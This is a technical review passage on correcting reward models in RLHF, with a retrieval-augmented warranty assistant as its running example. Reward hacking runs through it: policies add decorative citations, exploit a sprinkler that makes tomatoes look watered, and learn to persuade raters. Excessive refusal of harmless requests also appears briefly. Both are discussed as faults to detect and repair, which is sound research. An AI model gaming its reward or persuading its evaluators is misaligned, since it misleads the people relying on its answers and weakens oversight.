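A rule could give 0 to any answer whose cited page doesn't contain the customer's model number. One expert's verdict would then affect questions about every router the company sells. The rule would also give 0 to an answer that cites a general warranty page covering the whole range without listing the models.

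Changing a weight is less precise. If a reward adds a citation score to an answer score, halving the weight on the citation score weakens the incentive for useful citations as well as decorative ones.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) construct a readable list of weights for a reward model, which does not come with one. They compare answers from a model trained by RLHF with answers from the same model before that training, and fit a new reward that explains the difference. They then break this reward into a weighted sum of features, such as restating the question or adding needless caveats. A feature counts as suspect if its contribution to the reward on known examples of reward hacking is more than two standard deviations above its normal contribution. Finally, they train the model again with the suspect features removed or penalised.

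In a synthetic test, penalising these features reduced the gap between the proxy reward and a reward model treated as the truth from 1.86 to 0.41. In a test of excessive caution, the model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about 91% of harmful ones. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of each kind of hacking. In the invented audit earlier, 12% of high-reward answers cited another router's page, so finding 100 of them would mean reviewing about 830 answers. The method also works only after training, so it repairs a policy that has already learned to hack the reward.

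### Refitting the reward model

Refitting lets the reward model generalise from a judgement to similar cases. It might learn from the expert's verdict to compare model numbers. It might also learn to give lower scores to answers that rely on that warranty page, even when a customer owns the router it covers. The team can't list the affected answers in advance.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared refitting with rewriting the judge's instructions. One policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. An LLM judge based on the same model as the policy supplied the reward, while a stronger Claude model played the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores set the upper limit. The table shows how much of that improvement each cheaper method achieved:

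| Change to the judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| New written criteria | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 expert judgements, then 1,500 more per update | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on more judgements | 100% (20,000, then 10,000 per update) | 100% (6,000, then 3,000 per update) |

New criteria helped with the stories but not with the plans, and rewriting them again later added little. Fine-tuning did much better, but at first it tended to make the judge agree less with the expert, so it needed thousands of judgements before it was safe to use. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences in the table mean little.

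The form of the feedback mattered too. With a reward model trained on the expert's scores alone, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update, although this model had as much data as the largest story version. Written comments without scores worked as well as comments with scores. This suggests asking raters for a short reason, such as "this page covers a different model", as well as a verdict.

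A team also has to decide what to do with old labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of feedback on general instructions, with a larger reward model as the labeller. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Refitting on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from every round, but it takes more compute each round. A team with few corrections may also need to repeat them in the training data, as in RLTHF. Most methods improved little after the third round, and none eliminated over-optimisation.

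Refitting the reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, while policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The starting point and other training settings therefore affect how well a correction seems to work. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), retraining the reward model during the run raised a summariser's win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%, as judged by another reward model. But ordinary PPO with a new KL term reached 67.5%, so the retraining may account for only part of the gain.

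### Preference-Based Reward Repair

An automatic reward that needs correcting may still be mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep it and learn an addition:

r_new = r_proxy + g

Here g is a neural network that outputs a correction for each step the policy takes. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with g at zero and repeats four steps:

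1. Train a policy on the current r_new.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy k times each. The reference policy might imitate a few human demonstrations.
3. Pair every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, and ask which is better. This gives k² comparisons.
4. Retrain g on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reference policy exposes errors that the current policy's outputs might hide. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, also adds a learned correction to an existing reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried its approach on a simple gardening task, the policy always went to the same place, so the comparisons gave no information about anywhere else and the correction never fixed the problem. The reference policy can be poor as long as it behaves differently from the current policy, and even a randomly initialised one worked about as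 well.

PBRR trains g by minimising a loss with three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L₊ + λ₂L₋

- L_pref adds up −log σ(r_new(preferred) − r_new(other)) over all the comparisons.
- L₊ is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the pairs that r_proxy ranks as people did.
- L₋ is the average of g(preferred)² over the pairs that r_proxy ranks the other way.

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two trajectories in a pair, and g(τ) is the total correction over a trajectory, with later steps counting slightly less. L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. L₊ keeps g near zero for pairs the proxy already ranked correctly.

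Either raising the preferred trajectory's reward or lowering the other's would fix a wrong ranking. L₋ penalises any change to the preferred trajectory's reward, so g mostly lowers the reward of the trajectory that the proxy wrongly favoured. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this because reward hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high. They set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs the proxy ranked correctly, so the restrictions on g weaken as those pairs accumulate.

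### How well the repair worked

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated control tasks whose proxy rewards lead to bad behaviour:

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Pays the agent for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Controlling self-driving cars near a motorway on-ramp | Rewards average speed, so the cars block the ramp | 361 |
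| Giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
| Setting Covid-19 restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so they continue when infections are low | 6,241 |

The preferences came from a program, not people. It compared pairs of trajectories using the true reward and made random errors, more often when the two were close in quality.

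PBRR faced five alternatives:

- training on the unchanged proxy while keeping the policy close to the reference policy
- learning a reward from scratch, using the comparisons that the reward models were least sure about
- learning a reward from scratch while keeping the policy close to the reference policy
- the method from *Residual Reward Models*, which learns a correction with L_pref alone
- that same kind of correction, with the policy kept close to the reference policy

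After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of all five alternatives on every task except traffic control, where it matched learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten all of them on every task. In a larger test with nine runs per method, it was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on three tasks, again excluding traffic control. Once PBRR had started collecting preferences, no alternative was significantly better.

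Both the reference policy and the new loss contributed to PBRR's performance. With L_pref alone, PBRR was less stable and performed worse on all four tasks. In the tomato task, using only L_pref led g to raise the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the new policy copied the reference policy and never explored the rest of the grid. Even with the full loss, the competing repair methods matched PBRR's efficiency only in traffic control.

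Even a reduced number of preferences can be large. Two rounds took 722 comparisons on the smallest tasks and 12,482 on the pandemic task. At the $4 per judgement used in the weekly budget, these would cost about $2,900 and $50,000.

PBRR did worse on the tomato task when the researchers made the labels noisier, so that a pair the program had labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time. It also fell short of near-optimal performance when the starting reward was a random network with no information about the task. On the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than usual eventually made the policy worse, so a repaired reward can still be over-optimised.

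The method can also stop too early. If the current policy beats the reference policy and the proxy ranks them correctly, g doesn't need to change to fit the comparisons, even if a much better policy exists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a version that looks for more informative comparisons when necessary, and they prove, under simplified conditions, limits on how much performance it loses while learning. They turned this search off in the main experiments because it was impractical for complex rewards.

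### An illustration for RAG

These experiments tested PBRR on control tasks with simulated preferences, not on RAG, so applying it to RAG is an inference. The following example is invented.

A proxy reward gives 1 for the correct warranty period and 0.1 for every cited page after the first. Answer A, from the current policy, gives the right period and cites six pages, none of which supports it. It earns 1.5. Answer B, from the policy before reinforcement learning, gives the same period and cites the one page that confirms it. It earns 1.0. A person prefers B, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives B only a 38% chance of winning:

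σ(1.0 − 1.5) = σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38

Lowering A's reward by 1 raises that chance to 62%. Raising B's by 1 would do the same, but L₋ makes that option more expensive:

| Correction | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance that B wins | L₋ for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0 | 38% | 0 |
| −1 to A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 62% | 0 |
| +1 to B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 62% | 1 |

The size of the correction is arbitrary here, because with only this comparison, nothing in the loss would stop g from lowering A's reward much further.

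The bigger risk is that g learns to penalise having many citations instead of having bad ones. A differs from B in both the quality and the number of its citations, so g might subtract 1 from every answer with six or more citations. Suppose another customer asks for the warranty periods of seven routers. Answer C cites seven necessary pages, and the proxy gives it a reward of 1.6. Answer D gives the same periods but cites a page for only one router, and its reward is 1.0. The proxy correctly favours C, giving it a 65% chance of beating D. After the correction, C's reward falls to 0.6 and its chance to 40%. The policy would learn to leave out citations that the customer needs.

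Adding a human comparison of C and D to the training data would help, because both L_pref and L₊ would then penalize lowering C's reward. But g also needs inputs that distinguish A from C. If its only input is whether an answer has six or more citations, it gives both the same correction. Ignoring the L₊ and L₋ penalties, the correction that best fits the two comparisons is −0.55. B then has a 51% chance of beating A, and C a 51% chance of beating D. The team could have got almost the same result by deleting the citation bonus, which would make both pairs ties. To lower A's reward without changing C's, g needs the cited passages or a reliable support checker's verdict as input.

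PBRR would also need to collect comparisons differently. Comparing answers to different questions makes little sense, so pairing each of 19 answers from one policy with each of 19 from the other would produce 361 judgements about a single question. A RAG team would probably learn more from one or two pairs on each of several hundred questions. The team should include questions that need many sources, especially if the reference policy rarely cites more than one page.

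### Storing feedback and leaving the reward alone

A team can also give people's corrections to the system as text. Pelc and colleagues at Intel did this with their second index, which is part of a system called FLARE. A language model combines each user's comment with the conversation around it, then extracts factual corrections and general advice about style. GPT-4o merges duplicates and tries to resolve conflicts. FLARE adds relevant factual corrections to the retrieved documents and adds style advice to the generator's instructions.

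Besides its gain on trivia questions, FLARE raised the average score on a set of 68 fictional dialogues from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5. The researchers had removed 30% of the background text and used the complete text to generate the feedback, so they treated the result mainly as a check that the system worked.

Their test on Intel's own technical documents was more realistic. It used 210 comments that, over the course of a year, employees or customers had left after disliking an answer, and 80 reworded versions of earlier questions. FLARE found relevant feedback for 95% of the questions but used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, the prompt included a user's explanation that a manufacturer didn't use a certain model, but the new answer still said that it did.

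Storing feedback can still work better than retraining when the next question needs the same correction. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared PatchRAG, which stores each question with its corrected answer and supporting evidence, with RAFT, which fine-tunes the generator. After both methods received feedback on reworded versions of the test questions, PatchRAG's average score on three question-answering benchmarks rose from 52.6 to 62.3, while RAFT's rose from 52.5 to 57.3. PatchRAG could also use a correction almost immediately, without training. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning with a corrected reward. It also doesn't show how far either method generalises, because the test questions needed the same corrections as the feedback.

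Bad feedback spreads through a store too. On HotpotQA, PatchRAG scored 52.5 when the stored answers were correct and the evidence came from an automatic search. When half the answers were wrong, it scored 42.6, below the 44.8 it scored before the new feedback.

Some stores hold general advice instead of answers. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a language model saves criticism of its writing as guidelines in files and chooses which files to read before a new task. Scores on later tasks improved when the model found and followed the right guidelines, in one example from 0 to 9.2 out of 10.

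For the warranty assistant, a stored correction could fix the answer to the next question about the same router within minutes, and the team could delete it if it turned out to be wrong. It probably wouldn't help a customer with a different router whose answer cites the wrong page for the same reason. If the team later trains the policy on the old reward, that reward will still favour answers with decorative citations.

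## Repeated feedback compared with one-off labelling

A corrected reward can also go out of date. Suppose the team has refitted its reward model, which now gives low scores to answers that cite another router's page. The policy keeps training against it and soon writes answers unlike any that people have labelled. The experiments below tested repeated labelling and some alternatives. None of them used a RAG system, and all of them replaced the human judges with a program or a language model.

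### Why a fixed reward model gets worse

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and each update moves the policy's answers further from them. Collecting more labels at the start doesn't fully solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows mathematically that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers can produce the wrong reward model for a later policy. A reward model is usually too simple to match people's preferences everywhere, so training makes it accurate where there are labels but can leave large errors elsewhere. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the true reward rose at first, then fell as the policy left the labelled area.

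Training also favours the errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, split the score into two parts:

reward = true quality + error

The training algorithm uses only the total, so it strengthens an overrated answer as readily as a better one. Suppose the policy writes 16 equally good answers to a question, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring answer's reward will then be about 1.8 too high on average. A reward model can therefore be right on average and still overrate the answers that training strengthens most.

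In a RAG system, the reward model can become less accurate even if the policy doesn't change. If the company extends its warranty from two years to three, a reward model that has learned to score "two years" highly will keep doing so. One that compares the answer with the retrieved passage should be more reliable, as long as the passage comes from the new page. Customers may also start asking about a new kind of router that hardly appears in the old comparisons. The KL term slows the policy's drift, though it also holds back some real improvements, and it doesn't help the reward model handle new documents or questions.

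### From fixed labels to repeated rounds

Measuring over-optimisation with people would mean asking them to judge the policy repeatedly during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's labels, then trained the policy against the smaller model. With enough training, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Most later experiments on the problem, including several described here, use some version of this set-up.

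Wolf and colleagues trace iterated RLHF to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and others, who repeated the labelling because their reward model had few labels for high-scoring answers and was unreliable on them. GopherCite's rounds of rating date from the same year. It remained unclear whether repeated labelling eliminates over-optimisation, delays it or replaces one form with another.

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, repeated feedback reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Their simulated labeller had 7 billion parameters and their smallest reward models had 70 million, so some of the remaining error may come from the reward model's size rather than a shortage of labels.

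### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest reported saving from repeated feedback comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Answers that receive labels | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices |
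| Online | Two of the current policy's 16 answers, picked at random | After every batch of 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The two of those 16 whose comparison should be most informative | After every batch of 64 choices |

The offline procedure uses one-off labelling. The periodic procedure retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points each time, using all the choices so far. The two online procedures adjust the existing models slightly after each batch, which takes much less computing than frequent retraining.

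The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the judge. It scored both answers, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and chose between the answers at random using that probability. The 200,000 training prompts covered general tasks such as writing, coding, summarising and maths.

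In the online procedure, each choice first updates the reward model. The policy then learns from the labelled pair and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. It also trains on 64 new prompts using only the reward model's scores. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy from the choices without a reward model, but the results were not competitive.

The information-directed procedure adds 100 scoring heads to the reward model. A head is a small network that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a reward. The heads start from different random values, so they tend to disagree where the choices so far leave room for doubt. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the procedure selects the pair with the largest

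variance across heads of σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose two answers differ only in wording, and every head gives each a 50% chance of winning. The variance is 0. In another pair, one answer cites the right warranty page and the other the wrong one. Half the heads give the first answer a 90% chance and half give it 10%. The average is again 50%, but the variance is 0.16, so this pair goes to the judge. A rule that flagged pairs with nearly equal average rewards would treat both pairs the same. Both rules miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence.

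Online training also had a stability problem: after some number of batches, performance collapsed. The researchers fixed this by adding a small positive number, ε, to the signal that strengthens or weakens an answer:

signal = (probability that the answer wins) − 0.5 + ε

Without ε, an answer with an 80% chance of winning gets +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. If ε is 0.01 (an invented value), they get +0.31 and −0.29, so their total is +0.02 instead of zero. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results. The paper shows that this "affirmative nudge" helps but doesn't explain in detail why.

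### How far the tenfold saving carries over

Online training with information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 judgements to match the result of offline training on 200,000. At the $4 per judgement used earlier, that would cost less than $80,000 instead of $800,000. The offline baseline was not especially weak, since the researchers saved versions of its policy during training and kept the best one. Online updating accounted for part of the gain, and selecting informative pairs added more.

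The length of the period also matters. After 20,000 choices, the periodic procedure would still be collecting labels on the starting policy's answers, so a team that could collect only that many choices would not benefit from repeated feedback.

The paper's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues extended their fitted curves to predict that a million choices would match a billion collected offline. The billion is 5,000 times as many as they tested.

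The simulator was also an unusually convenient judge because it answered immediately and its preferences never changed. Wen and colleagues' raters, by contrast, made more mistakes as the policy learned to persuade them. The same simulator measured final performance, so a policy that exploited its quirks would have appeared to improve. By its own account, the paper doesn't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

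Human judges would slow the procedure down. Twenty thousand choices fill about 313 batches, and each batch has to be complete before the next update. At six minutes per judgement, 64 raters working at the same time would need about 31 hours, and four raters would need about 500 hours each.

Frequent updates don't help if the comparisons are uninformative. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for a simplified problem with a fixed set of answers. In a RAG version of the paper's example, answer A cites the right page and deserves a reward of 1, while B and C cite wrong pages and deserve 0. An "optimistic" algorithm favours answers that might turn out to be good. If nobody has compared B or C with A, either could still be better than A as far as the algorithm can tell, so the policy keeps writing B and C. People then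 compare B with C, which doesn't show whether either is better than A.

Li and Yan show that one existing algorithm has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this, for a time that grows exponentially as the KL term weakens. Comparing every new answer with one from a fixed, poor policy doesn't solve the problem either, because the new answer almost always wins. They propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous version. Their guarantees cover only the simplified problem, not language models in general.

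### Reusing old labels

Off-policy corrected reward modelling, the method in the paper of that name, refits the reward model without collecting anything new. It gives more weight to labelled pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = [P_now(winner) × P_now(loser)] / [P_start(winner) × P_start(loser)]

P_start and P_now are an answer's probabilities under the starting policy and the current one. If the winner is now three times as likely and the loser twice as likely, the pair's weight is 6. If both are half as likely, it is 0.25. After each refit, the policy trains against the new reward model and stays close to its most recent version instead of the original.

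These are the win rates against reference answers after three stages of training. The larger reward model that supplied the labels also judged the results:

| Task and policy | Ordinary PPO | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (average of three runs) | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

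The gains on chat are small and come from single runs. The earlier ablation showed that changing the KL term alone could produce much of the improvement on summaries.

It is also unclear how much the weights themselves contribute. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the raw weights can become enormous, and the researchers raise them to the power of 0.001 to limit their size. If every token in two 50-token answers became twice as likely, the raw weight would be 2¹⁰⁰, but this step would reduce it to about 1.07. Refitting with equal weights would show whether such small differences matter, but the paper's main ablations don't include this test.

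Reweighting the labels cannot add information they lack. If none of the labelled answers cited another router's page, the reward model has no examples to learn from that doing so is a fault. The formula also assumes that the questions and people's preferences between any two answers stay the same. A new warranty page can reverse those preferences, and reweighting the old labels would then reinforce the wrong answer.

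### Reading the policy's internal state

R2M, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), also avoids new human labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy predicts its next token. These numbers change as the policy trains, so they carry information about its drift that the text alone may lack.

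After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores in the group of answers. R2M trains only the scoring head and the part that reads the hidden states, which limits the compute needed.

The researchers tested R2M with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. In the table, the chat column gives win rates for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. The other column gives win rates for summaries by a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model:

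| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on existing preference data | 32.2% | 67.3% |
| Updated from its own rankings, without hidden states | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

The hidden states made a clear difference, as replacing them with random noise lowered the chat result to 26.4%. With Llama 3, the reward model's accuracy on separate preference data rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, so R2M improved the reward model as well as the policy.

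But R2M still uses its own rankings as if they were correct. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with decorative citations, the top-scoring answer in a group will probably have them, and the update will reinforce that bias. A person who opened the cited page could correct the ranking.

The main experiments on R2M and off-policy correction don't compare either method with collecting new human labels on the current policy's answers. They show that these methods can improve on a fixed reward model without new labels, but not how much of the benefit of repeated feedback they recover.

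### When repeated retraining goes wrong

New labels carry a risk of their own, because the policy's answers determine what the reward model learns next. Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for a loop that works roughly like this:

1. The reward model overrates some kind of answer, and the policy writes more of it.
2. The next round of labels is mostly about that kind of answer.
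3. Retraining may correct those scores, but the reward model remains unreliable on answers with few labels.
4. The policy moves on to other answers that the reward model overrates, and the loop repeats.

In the worst case, retraining reinforces the original error, which can happen even when every label is correct. The usual algorithms hold the reward model fixed while they update the policy, so they do not account for how the policy's answers will change the next reward model.

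Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an estimate of that effect to the reward. In its simplest form,

corrected reward = r − γ × (r − U) × s

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and s measures how easily training on the answer would change its score. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones.

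A team doesn't know U, so a more practical version uses the change in the score since the last update of the reward model:

corrected reward = r_new + γ × (r_new − r_old)

Suppose retraining lowers the score of an answer with six useless citations from 1.5 to 1.1 and raises the score of a well-cited answer from 0.9 to 1.0. The answer with useless citations still scores higher. With γ set to 1, the corrected rewards are 0.7 and 1.1, so the well-cited answer now scores higher. For reward models trained on comparisons, a related formula uses the difference between two answers' scores.

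They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with 500 general prompts, and a frozen Llama model of the same size supplied the preferences. Another language model compared the trained policies' answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary repeated retraining in 63.22% of comparisons. However, it used the preference model to assess all eight candidate answers to each prompt, which gave it far more information than ordinary retraining had.

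The practical version won 54.63%, with 374 ties. The paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

Simpler precautions may work as well. In a small simulation with a known true reward, using a larger reward model largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all past data also brought the policy close to the best possible result, but keeping only the latest 500 examples didn't reliably help. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling labels from every round works best. A RAG team should probably try both precautions before adding FPO.

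### When to collect new labels

These experiments don't provide a threshold for RAG systems, but they suggest that one-off labelling should be enough when the policy stays close to the answers that people judged and the documents and questions stay much the same. The policy might stay close enough in a short training run with a strong KL term. One-off labelling may also be enough for a system that picks the best of a few answers from an unchanged generator, because the answers still come from the model whose output people labelled. Faults that a dependable rule can catch may need no new labels.

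Several signs suggest that the old labels are no longer enough:

- The reward rises while people's ratings of randomly chosen answers stay flat or fall.
- Answers gain more of something that people don't value, such as extra citations, as the reward rises.
- Audits find kinds of error that the original comparisons didn't contain.
- The company replaces important documents, or customers start asking about something new.

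A small set of fresh comparisons tests more directly whether the reward model still matches human judgement. In an invented example, the model's preferences matched people's on 80% of 200 comparisons held back from the original labels. A month later, they matched on 68% of 200 new comparisons between the current policy's answers. The drop was 12 points, give or take about 8.5, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. At $4 each, the new judgements cost $800.

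However, the new answers may be harder to tell apart because training has made them more alike. The team can check this by having a second person judge both sets. If the two people also agree much less often on the new pairs, at least part of the drop probably comes from the comparisons being harder.

To find the cause of a real decline, the team can run the starting policy on the current questions and documents and have people compare its answers. If the reward model does well on these answers but badly on the current policy's, the policy has probably drifted, and the team needs labels on its latest output. If the reward model does badly on both, the questions or documents have probably changed, and the team should also recheck the old labels before pooling them with new ones. Otherwise, comparisons that correctly favoured "two years" under the previous warranty will keep training the reward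 model to prefer an answer that is now wrong.

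## Testing the whole loop in a live system

The experiments on repeated feedback used simulated judges and no retrieval. The fullest test with real users of a RAG system comes from Bai and colleagues, who ran Dynamic Memory Alignment (DMA) on an assistant at a large telecommunications and cloud company. For several months, DMA kept updating the reranker based on users' reactions, and a randomised trial compared the updated reranker with a fixed one. A language model scored the users' satisfaction. The test described below, which uses equal numbers of labels, is only a proposal.

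### A forerunner with simulated users

Many of the same researchers had already published *Pistis-RAG* in 2024. When a user copies an answer, asks for a new one or dislikes it, *Pistis-RAG* treats that action as a label on the whole list of material behind the answer. Its published experiments, however, used simulated users. In the version from July 2024, Llama-2-13B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with five worked examples in its prompt. A correct answer counted as a copy, a wrong one as a request to regenerate, and a missing one as a dislike.

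The score rose from 50.0% to 54.65%. It was 52.8% without the steps that generate several answers and check them for consistency, so the ranking stage trained on feedback added about 2.8 points. The simulated users could always tell a right answer from a wrong one, which real customers often can't do.

### From feedback to a ranking

DMA trains only the ranking of documents. The generator, Qwen2-72B, stays fixed, so any gain has to come from which documents it receives and in what order. Each kind of feedback trains a different model:

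| Feedback | Example | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A thumbs-up on one passage | A scorer that rates each document separately |
| List | Copying or regenerating an answer | A scorer that ranks the documents in a list |
| Answer | A preference between answers written from two lists | A reward model that scores a whole list |

The document scorer learns to predict the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and votes that seem less reliable count for less. List feedback is harder to use because it gives one score, S, for all the documents together. DMA divides the credit by position:

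target share of document j = exp(S × δ_j) / (sum of exp(S × δ) over the list)

The factor δ gets smaller further down the list, and the list scorer learns to reproduce these shares. Bai and colleagues don't publish their values for S or δ. Suppose that a copy scores 1, a dislike scores −1, and δ is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for a list of three:

| User's action | First document | Second document | Third document |
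|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the answer | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Dislikes the answer | 21% | 35% | 44% |

Copying gives the first document the most credit even if the generator found the warranty period in the third. With these values, a dislike reverses the order, so the third document moves up whether or not it is better. Bai and colleagues call these targets heuristic and use them only to give reinforcement learning a reasonable starting point.

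The reward model for lists uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn from the comparisons. DMA produces both answers with the same generator, prompt, temperature and random seed to reduce the effect of randomness in generation. A good list can still lose if the generator's answer misrepresents its contents.

PPO then trains the list scorer as a policy that builds a ranking one document at a time, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(its score). If three documents score 2, 1 and 0, their chances of being ranked first are 67%, 24% and 9%. The reward is the reward model's score for the documents at the top of the finished list. The KL term compares the policy with its previous version, not the original, so it limits each update but not the total drift over several months.

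Finally, DMA trains a small, fast model to imitate the larger ones (distillation). This model consists of 10,000 decision trees and typically ranks a list in under 10 milliseconds. It learns to predict

target = α × σ(document scorer's score) + (1 − α) × σ(list policy's score)

where α sets the balance between the two. According to Bai and colleagues, distillation preserves the list policy's ordering, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the list policy gives the right warranty page 6 and another router's page 5. It would put the right page ahead 73% of the time, but σ squeezes the two scores to 0.998 and 0.993. If the document scorer's values after σ are 0.55 for the right page and 0.60 for the wrong one, and α is 0.5, the targets are 0.774 and 0.797. The wrong page now comes first. A correction that people made by comparing answers can therefore be lost before it reaches the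 live ranker.

### An update for every 500 pieces of feedback

DMA starts an update when it has collected about 500 new pieces of feedback, after discarding those with low confidence. It retrains the two scorers, runs PPO and distils the result. This takes about 10 minutes on eight A800 GPUs, or 1.3 GPU-hours. The team tests the new ranker in the background before users see its results.

Ten minutes is only part of what Bang and colleagues call correction lag, the time between a piece of feedback and consistently corrected answers. Collecting 500 usable pieces of feedback takes six hours if the assistant receives 2,000 a day, and five days if it receives 100. Even then, one correction among 500 may not change the ranking. Training for less time would save little and could do harm. When Bang and colleagues tested fine-tuned generators, using fewer training steps shortened the lag but sharply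 lowered performance on related questions.

It isn't entirely clear how much of DMA counts as reward refinement. Bai and colleagues write that PPO uses the "current" reward model, which suggests they retrain it, but their list of steps includes only the two scorers. If the reward model stayed fixed, new feedback would change the starting scores and the document scorer but not the reward PPO optimises.

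### The randomised trial

The researchers randomly assigned each session to DMA or to BGE-Reranker, a strong general-purpose reranker that they left unchanged. Both groups used the same retriever and generator. Technical support made up 37% of the questions, and most of the others were also technical, such as how to monitor performance or use the company's programming interfaces.

Few users rated their sessions, so the researchers used Qwen2-72B to label the user in each conversation as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. They dropped low-confidence labels and reported "satisfaction" as the share of sessions not labelled dissatisfied, which includes neutral sessions.

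| Version | Satisfaction | Difference from full DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Full DMA | 77.37% | |
| Without document feedback | 73.29% | −4.08 points |
| Without answer comparisons | 68.70% | −8.67 points |
| Without list feedback | 65.32% | −12.05 points |
| Static reranker | 62.11% | −15.26 points |

The 95% margins of error are less than half a point for the static reranker and full DMA, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Bai and colleagues give no session counts, but margins this small correspond to about 41,000 independent sessions with the static reranker and 47,000 with DMA. They also don't say how much feedback DMA used in total, so readers can't calculate how much it needed for each point gained in satisfaction.

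The three losses add up to 24.8 points, more than DMA's whole advantage, so they overlap and can't be treated as separate shares of the gain. The largest loss, 12.05 points, is the hardest to interpret because the list policy began from random weights when list feedback was removed, and that poor start may account for some of the loss. The researchers could have separated the effect of the poor start from that of the missing feedback by starting the policy from the static reranker's scores.

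The version without answer comparisons had no reward model and no PPO. Its 8.67-point drop is the trial's closest measure of how much learning a reward from people helped. But the drop combines the effects of removing the comparisons and removing reinforcement learning, and training the ranker directly on the same comparisons might have worked as well.

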